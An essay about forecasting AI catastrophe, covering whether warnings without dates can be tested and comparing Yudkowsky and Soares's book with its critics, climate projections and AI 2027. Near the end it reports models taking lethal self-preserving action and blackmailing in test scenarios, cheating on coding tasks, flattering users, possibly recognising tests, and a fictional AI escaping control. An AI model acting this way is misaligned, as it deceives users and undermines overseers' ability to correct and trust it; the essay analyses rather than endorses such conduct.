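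Wright's case is sound, since he told the story himself. (The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has him saying a thousand years, but both versions are in circulation.) Fermi's is weaker. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the same website, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When pressed, Fermi said he meant that it was a remote possibility, and when pressed again, he said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and Fermi reconsidered. So Fermi was estimating whether a chain reaction was possible, not when one would happen, and things that people give a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The exchange also shows why a number is useful, since Rabi could argue with 10% more easily than with "Nuts!"

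The history of the bomb also includes a fairly good prediction. In July 1941 a secret British committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The United States tested one in July 1945, a year and a half after that date, but the estimate was close enough to plan around. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that only insiders can time a breakthrough, though he thought even they could rarely see more than a year or two ahead.

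At a conference where well-known AI researchers were agreeing that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. Another named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50–60% of them right, and the researcher said they would not reach 80–90%. Within months a program reached about 70%, and Yudkowsky guessed that the researcher was getting nervous.

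However, the expert who had to commit to something specific was right, though narrowly. When the two years ran out, around the start of 2019, the best programs were still at about 70%, and one reached 90% later that year.

Answers about the distant future are much less stable. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 AI researchers, published in 2017, which asked when AI would be able to do everything people do. Those asked about "every task" gave even odds of it happening within 44 years, while those asked about "all occupations", which should mean nearly the same thing, gave even odds within 121. Yudkowsky thought they gave whatever answer sounded respectable. Commenters on his essay pointed out that the group asked about occupations had first been asked about a series of harder and harder jobs, which may have pushed their last answer later. Either way, the respondents can't have had a firm date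 in mind.

The essay's title comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky took this to mean that people fear looking foolish more than they fear fire, and argued that an alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that people would always be able to dispute the signs of AGI, as they could with the smoke, and that no event short of AGI itself would make everyone agree it was time to act.

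That prediction has held up well so far. ChatGPT frightened many people, some of whom signed the letter asking for a pause, but no agreement followed. By 2026 the head of Nvidia was saying that AGI had arrived, and plenty of people disagreed. Yudkowsky also gave "a significant chunk" of probability to there being little visible sign outside a secret project. That has held up less well, because AI companies have announced their aims and most of their progress in public.

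### Why a graph of computing power isn't enough

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) attacks a whole family of forecasts. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, calculated that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and expected human-level AI around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, so he was nearly right about the hardware, but human-level AI did not arrive.

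According to Yudkowsky, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building intelligent machines, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a reliable graph. The supply of computing power is rising, and the amount needed falls as knowledge grows, so the supply will one day meet the need. But nobody can work out when from the supply alone, even if they know it exactly.

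An invented example shows how much is unknown. Suppose everyone is sure that available computing power will double every year. AGI needs between a thousand and a billion times today's amount, which is 10 to 30 doublings. Better methods may halve that requirement every year, or may not reduce it at all. If they halve it every year and AGI needs only 10 doublings, it arrives in 5 years. If they don't reduce it and AGI needs 30 doublings, it arrives in 30 years.

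Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from its researcher Ajeya Cotra. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, it gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra had estimated how much computing it would take to train a neural network comparable to a brain. Yudkowsky objected that AI will use computation differently from a brain, just as it uses energy differently, and that nobody would forecast AGI by asking when computers can draw the brain's 20 watts. He noted that AI forecasters tend to predict a wait of thirty years, and he thought the report's careful treatment of uncertainty made it worse, because readers would place more trust in a report they should throw out.

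Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, as Yudkowsky expected. But it also finds that most of Cotra's assumptions held up better than those of her challengers, notably her assumption that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power. Yudkowsky mostly suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design would stall at something like "GPT-4". Models descended from the design, with new training methods added, have gone far beyond that level.

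His argument shows that nobody could have named the year, but it doesn't rule out giving a probability, as one commenter on the fire alarm essay explained. If you roll a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected wait never gets shorter, just as AI is always twenty years away for some forecasters. You can still calculate a 40% chance of a 1 within ten rolls and a 95% chance within sixty. AI is like a die with an unknown number of sides, so a forecaster can still give probabilities, though they will be much rougher.

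Yudkowsky more or less accepts this. In the 2021 post he writes that he must have some implicit probability distribution over dates, because his plans favour some futures over others. He says he hasn't tried to work out a median because he fears that numbers put into words would be "stupider" than his intuitions.

### A date would do harm

In the same passage Yudkowsky also worries that his feelings about timing "may be unwise to voice", because thinking about the subject is bad for people's mental health and others seem to have weaker defences than he does. This reason for refusing is compatible with the previous one, since a poor estimate that people will take too seriously is a good one to keep private. But it means that he is withholding feelings about timing as well as saying he can't know it.

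A near date could also do harm by making investors think that a prize is within reach. Yudkowsky expresses a similar worry when he says that he wouldn't draw attention to a technique he thought promising, because he doesn't want AGI to come sooner. Warnings have attracted AI builders before. According to the book, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major funder, and Sam Altman once credited Yudkowsky with an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. But the idea of superintelligence drew these builders, and withholding a date wouldn't have hidden that idea.

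The harm justifies silence only if silence prevents it, and that is doubtful. Frightened people keep wondering about the date when an expert won't name one, and they look for hints or go to somebody less careful. Yudkowsky's evidence about mental health is his own experience, which may be a fair guide to how some readers react but can't show that they would be calmer without a number. A speaker who admits to holding back a belief for the audience's good also gives the audience a reason to wonder what else the speaker is withholding, which is Schneider's problem of effectiveness and honesty again. Yudkowsky also disclosed part of his belief when he conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050".

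### The date makes no difference

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly justify not giving a date by dividing predictions into easy calls and hard calls. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* gives their example of an ice cube dropped into hot water, where nobody can predict the path of each molecule but anybody can predict that the ice will melt. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, they call the date of a new technology a hard call. They say they don't know "whether we have ten years left", when an AI will first have reason to fake a test, or when the point of no return will come. They call it easy to predict what happens to everyone if somebody builds superintelligence "anytime soon".

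The book gives no date for its central projection and sets no deadline. Mowshowitz warns readers not to conclude that humanity is doomed if there is no ban by, say, 2029, because the book describes a risk that grows as long as companies keep trying.

To explain why people should act now, Soares and Yudkowsky write in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* that a breakthrough could come tomorrow or might be a decade away, and that there is already far more evidence of danger than an aggressive international response requires. The fire alarm essay borrows a similar argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that if astronomers saw an alien ship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today.

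Russell's example shows that a distant date is no excuse for doing nothing, but the date still matters because people with thirty years would do different things from people with three. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he adds that anyone who wants to wait should produce a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to start, which nobody can write without an arrival date.

The worldwide treaty that he and Soares propose would also demand a lot. Nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and nobody could publish research on more efficient AI. Governments would have to be ready to destroy a forbidden data centre. If superintelligence were certainly fifty years away, governments could study the problem for a decade first, but with a one-in-five chance of it within ten years, waiting that long would be a gamble.

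The argument therefore needs a weak claim about timing, that the chance of superintelligence arriving soon is too big to ignore. This is much easier to defend than a specific year, but it still needs defending. The computer scientist Cal Newport complains in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that Yudkowsky doesn't defend it. He compares this to lecturing a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus* without explaining why anyone will soon be able to clone one. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Soares and Yudkowsky list companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI and say they are aiming for superintelligence, while nobody spends that much on cloning dinosaurs.

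### Hints

MIRI addresses timing in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, written after October 2024. MIRI writes that its researchers would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. Like Vinge's "I'll be surprised", this gives a range without probabilities. MIRI also reports Yudkowsky's guess that developers need between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT.

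Soares hinted at a date when he told the reporter of *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Readers will remember that better than any probability distribution. But it is weak evidence of when he expects the end, since retirement savings take decades to pay off and someone who expected the end in 2028 or in 2045 could equally well skip them.

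Yudkowsky's bet has a date and dollar amounts, but it reveals little about how likely he thought disaster was. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Astral Codex Ten describes this as 50-50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". But doubling the money over 13 years works out at about 5.5% a year above inflation, an ordinary interest rate for a loan, so someone who thought the world perfectly safe might have accepted the same terms.

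Taken together, the hints put both men's medians before the middle of the century, and probably well before. Audiences hear that, but they don't get a statement clear enough to score for accuracy. The refusal has therefore made the dates in the discussion vague without keeping them out.

### The missing ice

An institution can also refuse to give a number. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. It labelled the figures as excluding "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

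Ice sheets lose ice by melting and by sliding into the sea, and the sliding can speed up. After Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf broke apart in 2002, the glaciers behind it flowed much faster. Computer models of the time couldn't reproduce such behaviour, and IPCC scientists couldn't agree on how much of it to expect, so they assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rates of 1993 to 2003. They added that the top of their projected range would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher if the flow grew in step with temperature, that larger values were possible, and that they knew too little to give "a best estimate or an upper bound for sea level rise".

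Anyone who read all of that would have learned that the range had no upper limit. But 0.59 metres looks like one, and it was lower than the 0.88 metres in the previous report, so some newspapers announced that the panel had cut its forecast. The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, who thinks people exaggerate climate risks, told readers to expect about a foot. James Hansen gave a much higher figure in a paper published the same year, which complained of scientists' reticence. He supposed that ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level in the first decade and that this amount would double every decade, which comes to about 5 metres by the 2090s.

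| IPCC report | Projected rise by the end of the century, all emissions paths | How it handled rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m | Thought a large loss from West Antarctica very unlikely this century |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m | Left it out and gave no upper bound |
| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 m | Included it, and said a partial collapse in Antarctica could add several tenths of a metre |
| 2021 | 0.28–1.01 m | Included it, and said that nearly 2 m could not be ruled out if emissions were very high |

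The years and starting points differ slightly between reports, but the number that the panel withheld in 2007 would clearly have raised the range.

The historian of science Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, including Naomi Oreskes, argue in *Climate Change Prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", preferring the less alarming of two defensible estimates. They attribute this to the culture of science, which prizes restraint, scepticism and moderation, so that a dramatic result has to meet a higher standard than a dull one. Besides the ice sheets, they discuss how slow scientists were to predict ozone loss over the Arctic, and they cite measurements showing that seas had risen faster since 1990 than the IPCC's central projection.

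Brysse and colleagues have good evidence on sea level but weaker evidence for a general rule. The temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked were too high about as often as too low, which doesn't suggest a bias towards underprediction. The IPCC's 2007 reports also contained a dramatic error in the other direction, the false claim that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. That claim came from a different working group from the physical science group, which Brysse and colleagues mainly discuss. They acknowledge that scientists sometimes overpredict.

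The omission still shows that leaving out a number isn't neutral. The authors left out rapid ice loss because they didn't want to guess, but omitting it from the printed range amounted to guessing that it would add nothing.

### Silence or a wide range

A large advantage of refusing to give a date is that there is no deadline to miss. Yudkowsky and Soares won't have to explain themselves if 2030 passes without a catastrophe, whereas the climate scientists who gave dates for an ice-free Arctic had to explain why the ice was still there. The advantage is limited, though, because other people's dates can still hurt a speaker who gives none. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, safety experts worried that Washington was overreacting to AI's failure to live up to the hype, and that progress on regulation was at risk. Many of those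 experts had never promised anything about GPT-5. Refusing to predict also means giving up the trust that a correct prediction would earn, which is a real loss for anyone who knows enough to make one.

Warnings that give no date seem to lose little attention. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, the Yudkowsky and Soares book gave no date and still reached the *New York Times* best-seller list within three weeks of publication. An alarming title probably attracts attention the way an alarming year does.

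Refusing to give a date or a number does the most harm to people who have to plan. An engineer building a sea wall must choose a height, and a scientist who says only "we can't give an upper bound" doesn't help with that choice. The British government's 2009 climate projections therefore gave planners an extra, unlikely range for sea level rise, 0.93 to 1.9 metres by 2100, to test whether their designs could cope or be extended later. A government preparing for AI similarly needs to know whether it has ten years to train specialists or must use the ones it has.

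Giving a wide probability distribution over dates meets most of the objections to giving a date. It admits ignorance as fully as a refusal does, and it also shows how large that ignorance is. If the experiments on ranges and verbal caveats carry over to dates, a distribution reduces trust only slightly, while wording like "it could be tomorrow or a decade away" reduces it more. A distribution can also be useful when its median is badly wrong. Cotra's estimate of a 10% chance by 2031 was reason enough to start work in 2020, whatever one thought of her median of 2052.

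Yudkowsky would reply that people forget the 10% and remember the 2052, and that a wide distribution around a worthless median makes the median look more credible than it is. He has a point about what people remember, as Kokotajlo found with the newspapers. But readers who are given the numbers can at least go back to them. The IPCC set a reasonable model in 2021, when it gave a likely range, then separately named a much worse outcome that scientists couldn't exclude and said that they didn't know how probable it was. MIRI could do something similar by putting a percentage on how surprised its researchers would be if superintelligence were still more than twenty years away. If they said 10% and superintelligence hadn't arrived by the mid-2040s, that would count against them by a known amount.

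## The charge that undated warnings cannot be tested

Critics say that a warning without a date isn't a scientific claim, because nothing that happens could count against it. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in the 1930s that a scientific claim has to rule something out. "There will some day be a superintelligence" rules out nothing, because after any number of years without one, one could still arrive later. Adding "by 2030" would make the claim testable, because it would be false if there were no superintelligence by then.

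Popper's argument covers every bare claim that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist". Finding one unicorn would prove the claim, but failing to find one here doesn't show that there are none elsewhere. Claims about every case work the other way round, since one black swan refutes "all swans are white" but no number of white swans proves it.

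A date makes a claim of existence testable by limiting the search, but a description of the thing's properties can also make it testable. Popper's own example was element 72, whose existence followed from the periodic table. Chemists looked for it in vain until the physicist Niels Bohr worked out some of its properties from his theory of the atom. Researchers in Copenhagen then found it in zirconium ore in 1923. Bohr didn't say when anyone would find the element, but chemists could check the properties he predicted, and a wrong prediction would have counted against his theory.

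People also accept some undated predictions. Nobody can refute "all people are mortal", because nobody can confirm that a living person will never die. But it follows from "everybody dies before the age of 150", which a single 151-year-old would refute and which has survived billions of tests. A warning without a date can gain support in the same way if it comes with claims that people can check.

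### "If anyone builds it"

The main claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as reported in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), is that if anybody builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. This is a claim about every case, like "all swans are white", rather than a claim that something exists. A single superintelligence built with roughly today's methods would refute it if people were still alive afterwards.

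Nobody can run this test without building the thing the book warns against, and if the claim is true, nobody will be left to record the result. Even if people survived, the wording would let defenders say that the AI had been built with different techniques or wasn't good enough to count as a superintelligence. Because "will die" has no time limit, they could also say that a superintelligence that had run peacefully for five years was waiting. Adding "within ten years of its completion" would remove that last defense.

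Kraus reports that in the book Yudkowsky and Soares also expect superintelligence to arrive "at some point". They give reasons, including that no law of physics forbids it, but no year without superintelligence could refute the prediction.

### The Mechanize essay

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the fullest version of the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They run Mechanize, a company that helps AI developers automate people's jobs, and they open by saying that critics think their work "will destroy the world". They have a strong reason to want Yudkowsky and Soares to be wrong, which justifies checking their argument carefully but not dismissing it. MIRI's staff also have a stake, because they depend on donors who take the danger seriously.

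Their argument has several steps.

1. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about today's training methods, which they say will produce AIs with preferences very unlike people's.
2. Such a claim is credible only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it. Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence. But a theory with "no testable predictions about earlier systems" is, they write, "functionally unfalsifiable".
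3. The book offers almost no evidence from real AIs. In its main chapter on the subject, Yudkowsky and Soares spend about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary company and its AI.
4. Their online supplement lists six kinds of real misbehaviour, but these are rare and resemble human failings, not alien ones.
5. Yudkowsky and Soares don't let good behaviour count against them. They call chatbots "noisy sources of evidence", because companies trained them to seem friendly.
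6. They have done this before. They foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get them to behave helpfully, and afterwards said their theory had always allowed for both.
7. The theory rests on a poor comparison with evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. Evolution can act on the brain only through genes, which hold little of what a brain learns, whereas training adjusts every number in a neural network.
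8. Developers can make AI safe as they made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions and fixing what goes wrong.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book is closer to theology than to science.

The second step is the crucial one, and it seems fair. People who claim to know how training shapes an AI's preferences ought to be able to say something about the AIs that companies are training now. But some of the other steps are hard to reconcile with it. Barnett and colleagues say the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and they say this rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict that, it has failed a test, so it is wrong rather than untestable. They also treat the six kinds of misbehaviour as a test when they argue that a theory of "human drives" explains them better.

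The charge could still apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, though not to their theory. The theory might make predictions, and they might decline to accept each one that fails, much like the experts who gave Tetlock excuses after missed forecasts. A reader could check this by comparing what the two wrote before language models with what they say now, as Garfinkel did with Yudkowsky's record.

### A question about motives, and one about definitions

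The investor Marc Andreessen had made a blunter version of the complaint two years earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He called the fear of extinction "a profound category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no more wishes than a toaster. He asked those who warn, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?" He said the usual answer was that nobody could prove it wouldn't happen.

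The question about the danger zone is the more useful of the two because someone could answer it with a list of signs, without giving a date. Andreessen then questioned his opponents' motives, suggesting that some wanted to feel important, some were "paid to be doomers" and some had joined something like a cult. Someone could fit all of these descriptions and still have a testable hypothesis.

Andreessen's position does poorly by his own standard. If AI can't have goals because it is code, nothing an AI does could count as evidence against him, since it would still be code. He also gives no dates for his promises that every child will have an infinitely patient AI tutor and that wars will kill fewer people. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, also noticed that Andreessen describes AI as endlessly compassionate when discussing its benefits and as mere mathematics when discussing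 its dangers.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. The reviewer argues that under this definition any sufficiently intelligent system must shape the world, which makes their conclusion a tautology, true because of what its words mean. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and a mapping app can predict traffic without driving the car.

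That objection would work against a claim that every good predictor is dangerous, but it is weaker against a warning about machines that steer outcomes, because whether companies will build such machines is a question of fact. The reviewer wrote that language models can't act in the world and that traditional programming sets the goals in so-called AI agents. Developers now train the models themselves to carry out long tasks, so the reviewer's reassurance is less convincing now.

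### Predicting the end but not the middle

In 2024, before he wrote the essay, Barnett complained that MIRI's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe. Several of them seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused development, while he put it below 20%. He argued that anyone with a model good enough to justify such confidence should be able to use it to predict something that would happen sooner.

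Yudkowsky again answers that an outcome can be easy to predict even when the steps leading to it are hard to predict, and others in the argument offered examples. Nobody can say in which second a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. Anybody can guess that Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human player, will beat a human opponent, even though nobody can guess its next move.

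Those who made the charge also gave examples of forecasts that can be checked early. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next week. Scientists who project the climate of 2100 also project it for 2040 and 2070. People who correctly predicted millions of COVID-19 infections within five months also had a figure for the second month.

Both sets of examples are sound, but confidence in them comes from different sources. People trust the predictions about the atom and the chess program because they have watched many atoms decay and many chess games end. Nobody has watched a superintelligence arrive, so a prediction that one will needs other support. The asteroid example shows that a forecaster could find that support in smaller predictions that come true along the way. Barnett also doubted that the chess comparison fitted. It assumes that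 people and AI will play a single game with one winner, which is part of what Yudkowsky has to prove.

Kokotajlo, who takes dates much more seriously than MIRI does, defended its researchers by saying that a test always compares two theories. If a dog is in a burning room, a man who says the fire will spread and kill it has made a testable prediction if his opponent says the fire will go out. If his opponent says the fire will spread but the dog will be fine, their predictions differ only at the end, so neither can be tested against the other before then. MIRI expected powerful AI when most people thought it very distant or impossible, and it was right about that. Critics who now also expect powerful AI, but think it will be safe, hold a view as untested as MIRI's.

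One participant replied that Popper's asymmetry remains. If a religious leader says that a messiah will come some day, his followers can wait forever, but a sceptic who says it will never happen could be refuted tomorrow. This is true of final refutation, but evidence can also build up gradually, as it did against the forecaster who always put AI twenty years away. Counting quiet years as evidence, though, requires the forecaster to say how likely the event is in any given year, which people who refuse to discuss timing don't do.

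Barnett told Kokotajlo that he wouldn't call his views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had often made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo answered that his views were similar to MIRI's, only less extreme. So the same critic treated two warnings based on much the same theory differently, because Kokotajlo had published forecasts that others could check. It's a single case, but it shows that dated forecasts can earn credit from an opponent before any of them comes true.

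### Replies to the charge

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett and colleagues' essay also appeared, called it silly to answer a logical argument by saying there is no empirical evidence. The commenter argued that some dangers won't appear until AI is very capable. If a person can work out how a clever AI might deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry about later models, even if today's can't do it. The commenter added that when researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

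A warning can be sound without any precedent and still have a premise that people can test years before the disaster. When Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, nobody had ever produced a chain reaction in uranium. He reasoned that if each atom that split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms, and so on. Physicists could safely measure how many neutrons were released. That March, he and Walter Zinn did so at Columbia University and found about two for each split atom. If they had found well under one, his argument would have failed.

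Yudkowsky and Soares also have a good reason for giving little weight to friendly chatbots. Suppose companies train two AIs in the same way, and as a result the one that would stay friendly with great power behaves well today in 99% of conversations, while the one that would turn on people behaves well in 98%. Someone who starts with even odds about which AI they are talking to, and has one good conversation, should raise their probability that it is the one that would stay friendly from 50% to 50.3%. Millions of conversations would show precisely how often a chatbot behaves well, but nobody knows the two rates to compare that figure with.

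Barnett and colleagues reply with an analogy. Someone who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and without specific evidence the second idea is implausible. It is implausible because people have known many colleagues and almost none were poisoners. The cookies themselves are little evidence, since a poisoner would bring them too. The disagreement about AI is mostly about what to base such a judgment on. Barnett starts from past technologies, which mostly turned out well, and Yudkowsky and Soares start from all the goals a mind could have, few of which leave room for people.

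For the same reason, the misbehaviour on the supplement's list is weak evidence. One item is that in 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. S.K., who went through the essay line by line on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, traces this to an instruction from xAI not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The episode shows how easily a small instruction can go wrong, but it is little evidence of what a superintelligence would pursue.

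S.K. has stronger objections to the idea that AI's faults are only human ones. A version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged users to post about it on Reddit, which is hard to call a common human failing. Even if AI had only human drives, that would be little comfort, since people with ordinary human drives have committed genocide. A commenter on the other forum similarly argued that one selfish person with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous enough.

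The comparison with evolution is also less flawed than Barnett and colleagues think. Another commenter pointed out that although training adjusts every number in a network, it does so using a simple rule and a rough score, which could easily fit into DNA. Developers can change every number without knowing which changes produce an honest AI.

The critics' own theory is that developers can make AI safe by fixing one version after another. Barnett and colleagues support it with the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which did make models much more obedient. But that evidence comes from AIs that couldn't overpower anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill them, much as tests on Earth can't prove a spacecraft will survive near Mars.

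Kraus finds that they never explain why the break between the two should be so clean. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period, and give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. If AIs pass through such a stage, people will see problems while they can still fix them. This is a reasonable prediction, but Barnett and colleagues don't say what they would have to see during the middle period to conclude that the fixes weren't working. Without that, their theory, like the one they criticise, gets its decisive test only when somebody builds an AI that could win.

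### Dates and tests

A warning can be dated or undated and testable or untestable, and there are real cases of all four combinations. In the table, "testable" means that people could find evidence against the claim in time for it to matter.

| | Testable | Not testable in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Dated | Simon and Newell's forecast of a computer chess champion by 1967, which failed | Kurzweil's forecast that medicine will outpace ageing, whose date moved about 25 years in 25 years |
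| Undated | Szilard's warning about uranium, which depended on a count of neutrons | The claim that superintelligence will arrive "at some point" |

Kurzweil is in the table because the belief behind his dates escapes testing, even though each date is testable and the first has already failed. If a missed date leads only to another date, and never to less confidence in the theory that produced it, the dates do not test that theory. A listener who hears only the latest date may mistake it for a bold claim.

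"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" belongs at the bottom of the table, and its column depends on whether it comes with predictions about earlier AIs. A few good predictions would place it alongside Szilard's warning. Without any, it can't be tested until somebody builds a superintelligence.

### What an undated warning would have to predict

A prediction that answers the charge has to concern AIs that people can study safely, and it has to be public before the evidence comes in. A well-informed critic also has to be willing to bet against it, since otherwise its success proves nothing. Instead of naming a year, forecasters can say what will happen by the time AI can do a given task.

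Yudkowsky and Soares's theory suggests several predictions of this kind, and Barnett's belief in step-by-step fixes suggests the opposite ones.

| Subject | What the warning implies | What the critics' view implies |
|---|---|---|
| Training | AIs pick up drives nobody intended, and show them in new situations | Behaviour follows what developers reward |
| Repairs | Fixing one fault leaves others that surface in more capable models | Each version has fewer and milder faults |
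| Tests | More capable models behave better when they suspect a test | Good test results carry over to real use |

The evidence on training is mixed. After an update in 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter users extravagantly, which OpenAI hadn't wanted. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. Both cases fit the warning, but neither would have surprised its critics, because researchers had known about such failures before MIRI existed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track collected its reward by going back and forth along one straight piece.

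A more surprising result is what researchers call emergent misalignment. The AI researcher Owain Evans describes work in which models trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, went on to give harmful advice and deceive people about unrelated matters. That looks like evidence for the warning. But it can also mean that good and bad conduct come in bundles, so that training a model to be good in one respect might make it better in others. Yudkowsky took it that way, writing on Twitter in February 2025 that he wouldn't have predicted the result and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. So he does treat some evidence as relevant to his warning, though he said which way this result pointed only after seeing it.

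The critics have had some success on repairs. S.K. cites an investigation from August 2025 in which Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was the least likely of those tested to draw users into delusions. Its developers had trained it on tasks with checkable answers and on criticising its own work, not on pleasing people, so its behaviour followed its training. Yudkowsky has said that companies may well bring such delusions under control, with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". This remark illustrates the charge, because even patches that worked could be said to have only hidden the weirdness. He could make it testable by saying where the weirdness would turn up next.

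The evidence on tests is the most worrying, because it affects the other two. Several models took lethal action to preserve themselves in a fictional scenario that Anthropic wrote in 2025, and Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in another test. Bostrom had argued in 2014 that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and this behaviour matches his prediction. Barnett and colleagues can answer that people threatened with replacement also behave badly, and that a story written to provoke blackmail will sometimes produce it. S.K. adds that the most advanced models can probably tell when people are testing them. If so, developers can't take either good or bad results at face value, and those who rely on fixing the problems they see may detect fewer of them each year.

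The book's story begins with an AI called Sable, which Kraus describes as able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Sable escapes its makers' control, starts a pandemic and eventually turns itself into a superintelligence. An AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis in November 2026, and no catastrophe has followed. Yudkowsky and Soares offered the story as an illustration, so this outcome doesn't refute them. If they had written that an AI able to prove the hypothesis would probably try to escape, they would now have to explain this result, even though they had not named a year.

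## AI 2027: a named year and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo and his four co-authors share many of Yudkowsky and Soares's fears, but they put a year in their title. *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, describes month by month how a company might build superintelligence by the end of 2027, and how its AIs might later kill nearly everyone. By the end of 2025, White House advisers had publicly said that such fears were wrong. In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for the destruction of humanity to a later date. In November he and his colleagues concluded that one of the scenario's main steps would probably happen in 2027 after all.

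### Why people listened

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post describing the next five years of AI year by year. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, told his readers that Kokotajlo "got it all right", with some exceptions that he listed. His launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, says the 2021 forecast reads like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

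Alexander was helping to promote the new scenario, so he wasn't a neutral judge. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the old post with Kokotajlo and also found it "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo had predicted that by 2023 companies would spend over $100 million on training a model and earn enough to cover it, and both happened. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. For 2025, he wrote that developers would care less about bigger models and would have them work for longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating AIs, which is close to how today's AI agents work. He also named 2026 as the year of the AI assistant.

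He also wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda to leave liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology by 2026, and he told Collier that he "basically missed this". He thought new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, but the factories were delayed and the shortage got worse. He expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, but they mostly used maths, coding and web research.

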